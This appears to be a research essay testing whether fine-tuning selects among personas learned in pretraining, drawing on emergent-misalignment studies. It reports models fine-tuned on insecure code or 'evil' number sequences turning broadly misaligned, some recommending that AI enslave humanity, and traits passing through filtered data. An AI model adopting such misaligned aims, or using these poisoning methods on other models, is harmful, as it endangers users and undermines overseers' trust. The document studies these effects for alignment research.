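P₋ combines the badly behaved sources, P₊ combines the well-behaved ones, and α is the prior weight of P₋. If a function scores every sentence from −1 to +1 on a behaviour such as politeness, the model's average score is the weighted average of the two components' average scores.

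Any distribution can be split this way, so the equation alone doesn't constrain real models. The substantive assumption is that the components are distinguishable. Wolf and colleagues call one component β-distinguishable from another if, after any number of sentences from the first, the next sentence from it provides on average more than β nats of evidence for the first over the second. This β (unrelated to the β in DPO) corresponds to the 0.5 nats in the earlier calculation, but is measured per sentence.

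Huang, in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*, an informal note, applies a similar split to preference training. The exact solution behind DPO multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β). If α is now the weight of the aligned component, its odds change as follows:

new odds = α/(1 − α) × M_A/M_U

M_A and M_U are the averages of exp(r/β) over responses from the aligned and unaligned components. Training increases the aligned component's share of the mixture exactly when M_A is larger than M_U. Because exp(r/β) is never zero, training can shrink the unaligned component but not remove it. Huang concludes that the aligned share always grows if the reward is positively correlated with the aligned component's probabilities and negatively correlated with the unaligned component's. The proof has a gap, because taking the exponential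 can reverse a correlation when a few responses have very high rewards.

This formula also shows that rewarding good answers is different from selecting a good character. Suppose the teacher has a weight of 1% and gives the plain Moon answer 90% of the time, while the other sources give it 1% of the time. If the plain answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and β = 0.2, the teacher's share rises from 1% to 35%. Even with a very small β, it can't exceed 48%, because plain answers from the other sources earn the same reward. The exact solution also treats each prompt separately. Feedback about the Moon can affect answers about volcanoes only if training changes something the two prompts share, and the formula includes neither that step nor the number of labels needed.

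### Persona selection

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea of a mixture to a general account of AI assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who all work at Anthropic, say the idea isn't original to them. In this account, a language model learns a distribution over personas during pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Each post-training example, with input x and output y, raises the weight of the personas that would respond to x with y and lowers the weight of those that wouldn't. This produces a new distribution over possible versions of the "Assistant", the character that answers users. To predict how the trained model will behave, we should ask what the Assistant would do.

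Under this account, the model can still learn new skills. For example, no persona from pretraining knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it. The account also doesn't require a single, consistent character, since the text of a conversation can shift the distribution further.

Some of the evidence that a pretrained model is a mixture of sources comes from odd generalisation. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it went on to answer unrelated questions as though it were the 19th century, in one case giving the number of US states as 38. A writer who uses those names is more likely to have lived then. In another experiment, a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to be Pangolin, it replied in German, although its training included no examples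 of Pangolin doing so.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) build on an experiment they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, did so about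 50% of the time.

Three controls narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Broad misalignment also did not appear when the model was trained on the same insecure code but the user explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. The selection account predicts this third result. A person who secretly adds security flaws is probably malicious or careless, but a helpful teacher would also write insecure code on request, so requested insecure code is not evidence that its writer is unhelpful.

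The effect doesn't depend on code. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue number sequences under an instruction to be evil, then removed the instruction and trained the model on the resulting 14,927 sequences, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 were common. This produced misaligned answers, mostly to questions in a format similar to the training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice, using 6,000 requests in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in any one field made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong advice did so slightly more than obviously wrong advice. Other researchers have found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with as few as half a billion parameters, at rates of up to 40%. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a single rank-1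 adapter is enough to produce it.

Betley and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the same code before any post-training. The trained model answered every question with code, so the researchers placed the questions inside a web program and looked for misaligned text in the output. The version trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike the version trained on secure code. Post-training is therefore not necessary for the effect, which fits the idea that the bad characters come from pretraining. The measured rate is less reliable, because it can be hard to tell a malicious answer from insecure code.

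Mixing in ordinary data can suppress misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite a finding that at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure before misalignment appeared. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, with a rate of 18%. A Bayesian update can produce such a threshold. If each secure example counted against the malicious character three times as strongly as an insecure example counted for it, the two would balance when 75% of the examples were insecure. But nobody has measured this ratio, and a mixture of secure and insecure code fits a careless programmer better than a malicious one.

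### Other explanations of the same results

A simpler explanation is that a few internal features drive many kinds of bad behaviour, so training that strengthens them for code strengthens them everywhere. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are one version of this idea, in which the features are patterns of network activity that control character traits. Researchers have also found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active after training on bad examples. Amplifying it increases misalignment, and suppressing it has the opposite effect. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which supports persona selection. But a shared feature could spread bad behaviour even if the model isn't a mixture of sources and training doesn't update the odds of each source.

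Another explanation is forgetting, in which further training may overwrite safety training and let older behaviour return. Forgetting may contribute, but it doesn't by itself explain why training on secure code was harmless or why a base model, which had no safety training to forget, was affected. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on chemistry answers written by people, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, as selection predicts. The upvoted answers also caused some, which is harder for selection to explain because a good chemistry answer hardly seems to be evidence of a malicious author.

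The general rule may also be easier to learn than the narrow one. "Give harmful answers" is simpler than "give harmful answers about finance and behave well otherwise". Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found the general solution more efficient and more stable. Training can produce the narrow solution if a penalty keeps the model's other answers close to those of the original model. When Zhang and colleagues trained on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, none gave meaningfully less misalignment at a similar training loss.

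To test how much of the result was present before the narrow training, they also compared the pretrained and misaligned models' harmlessness scores on each question. The average correlation was about 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the variance. A statistical model based on the network's internal response to each question before the narrow training explained 20 to 50% of the variance in the later scores, leaving at least half unexplained. Both selection and forgetting would produce some resemblance to the pretrained model, so the correlation doesn't distinguish between them.

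The hardest case for selection involves numbers with no obvious meaning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, including 666, but another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned. Selection could explain this if the sequences contain statistical evidence about their author that people can't see, but the account doesn't predict the result if we have to run the experiment to find out which character the data favours.

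### Training as a Bayesian update

Gradient descent need not change the odds as Bayes' rule does. Take two sources and let a, the log odds of the wanted one, be the only number we train. Its weight is then w = σ(a). If every example favours it by exactly 0.5 nats, Bayes' rule adds 0.5 to a each time. Gradient descent on the usual loss, −ln p(y|x), with a step size of 1 adds

w · p_a(y|x)/p(y|x) − w

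This equals the increase in the weight under Bayes' rule, not the increase in the log odds. When w is one in a million, it is about 0.00000065, so raising w to 99% takes about 1.5 million steps instead of 37. Actual training may be much faster, because optimisers such as Adam rescale small gradients and a real network can change in many other ways. But the figure of 37 depends on the update rule as much as on the mixture.

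If fine-tuning worked like conditioning, putting the same examples in the prompt should have a similar effect. A referee notes in the *Peer Review File* for the paper by Betley and colleagues that emergent misalignment doesn't appear with in-context learning. The prompts may have had too few examples.

The 20% rate is also hard to explain on a strict Bayesian account. If each of the 6,000 insecure programs gave only 0.01 nats of evidence for a malicious character, the total of 60 nats would overcome prior odds of one in a million, and the model should answer as that character almost every time. Malicious characters may usually give harmless answers, or the model may have separate mixture weights for code and for conversation. Separate weights would fit the finding that misalignment increased when questions resembled the training data, but they would limit how far a few labels can generalise,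 because each context would need its own evidence.

Marks and colleagues think the strict view that fine-tuning amounts to conditioning is somewhat too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between an easy probability question and a request to help poison a city's water supply. The model filled in the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The base model favoured neither result on average. Evidence about the Assistant's character shouldn't change the model's prediction of how a user's coin lands, so training must have affected more than which character answers. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the Assistant persona accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour.

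### Measuring the sources

To predict how many labels are needed, we need to know what the sources are, and we can't work that out from the model's answers to a single question. Suppose a model recommends caution half the time. It could be an equal mixture of one source that always recommends caution and another that never does, or of two sources that recommend it 90% and 10% of the time. Longer texts help, because in a mixture of different sources the first half of a text is evidence about its source and so changes the predictions for the second half. Even then, many different sets of sources could fit the model's outputs about equally well.

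A fair test would fix the sources in advance, for example by writing descriptions of the wanted character and several plausible rivals. We could put each description in the base model's prompt and calculate the probability the model then gives the alignment examples. The average difference in log-probability between the wanted character and its closest rival estimates D, the evidence per example. Wolf and colleagues estimated possible values of their β for LLaMA models, so measurements of this kind are feasible.

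The prior odds are harder to estimate. We could sample answers without any description and count how often the wanted character appears, but a source with a weight of one in a million would take millions of samples. Alternatively, we could add examples to the prompt one at a time and plot the log odds of the two characters. If the mixture is right, the points should lie near a straight line with slope D, and extending the line back to zero examples gives the prior log odds, L. The predicted number of training examples for 99% is then

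n = (4.6 − L) / D

This prediction is worth testing because it could easily fail. We would fine-tune on increasing numbers of examples and see when the behaviour changes, including on prompts unlike the training data. As with the other assumptions, we should also test new behaviours, several stages of pretraining and an untrained network, which should have no characters for fine-tuning to select.

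Changing the pretraining text would be a sharper test. Making a character ten times as common should reduce the number of examples needed by only 2.3/D, or about five when D is 0.5. If the number fell by thousands, the extra text must have done something other than raise the character's prior odds.
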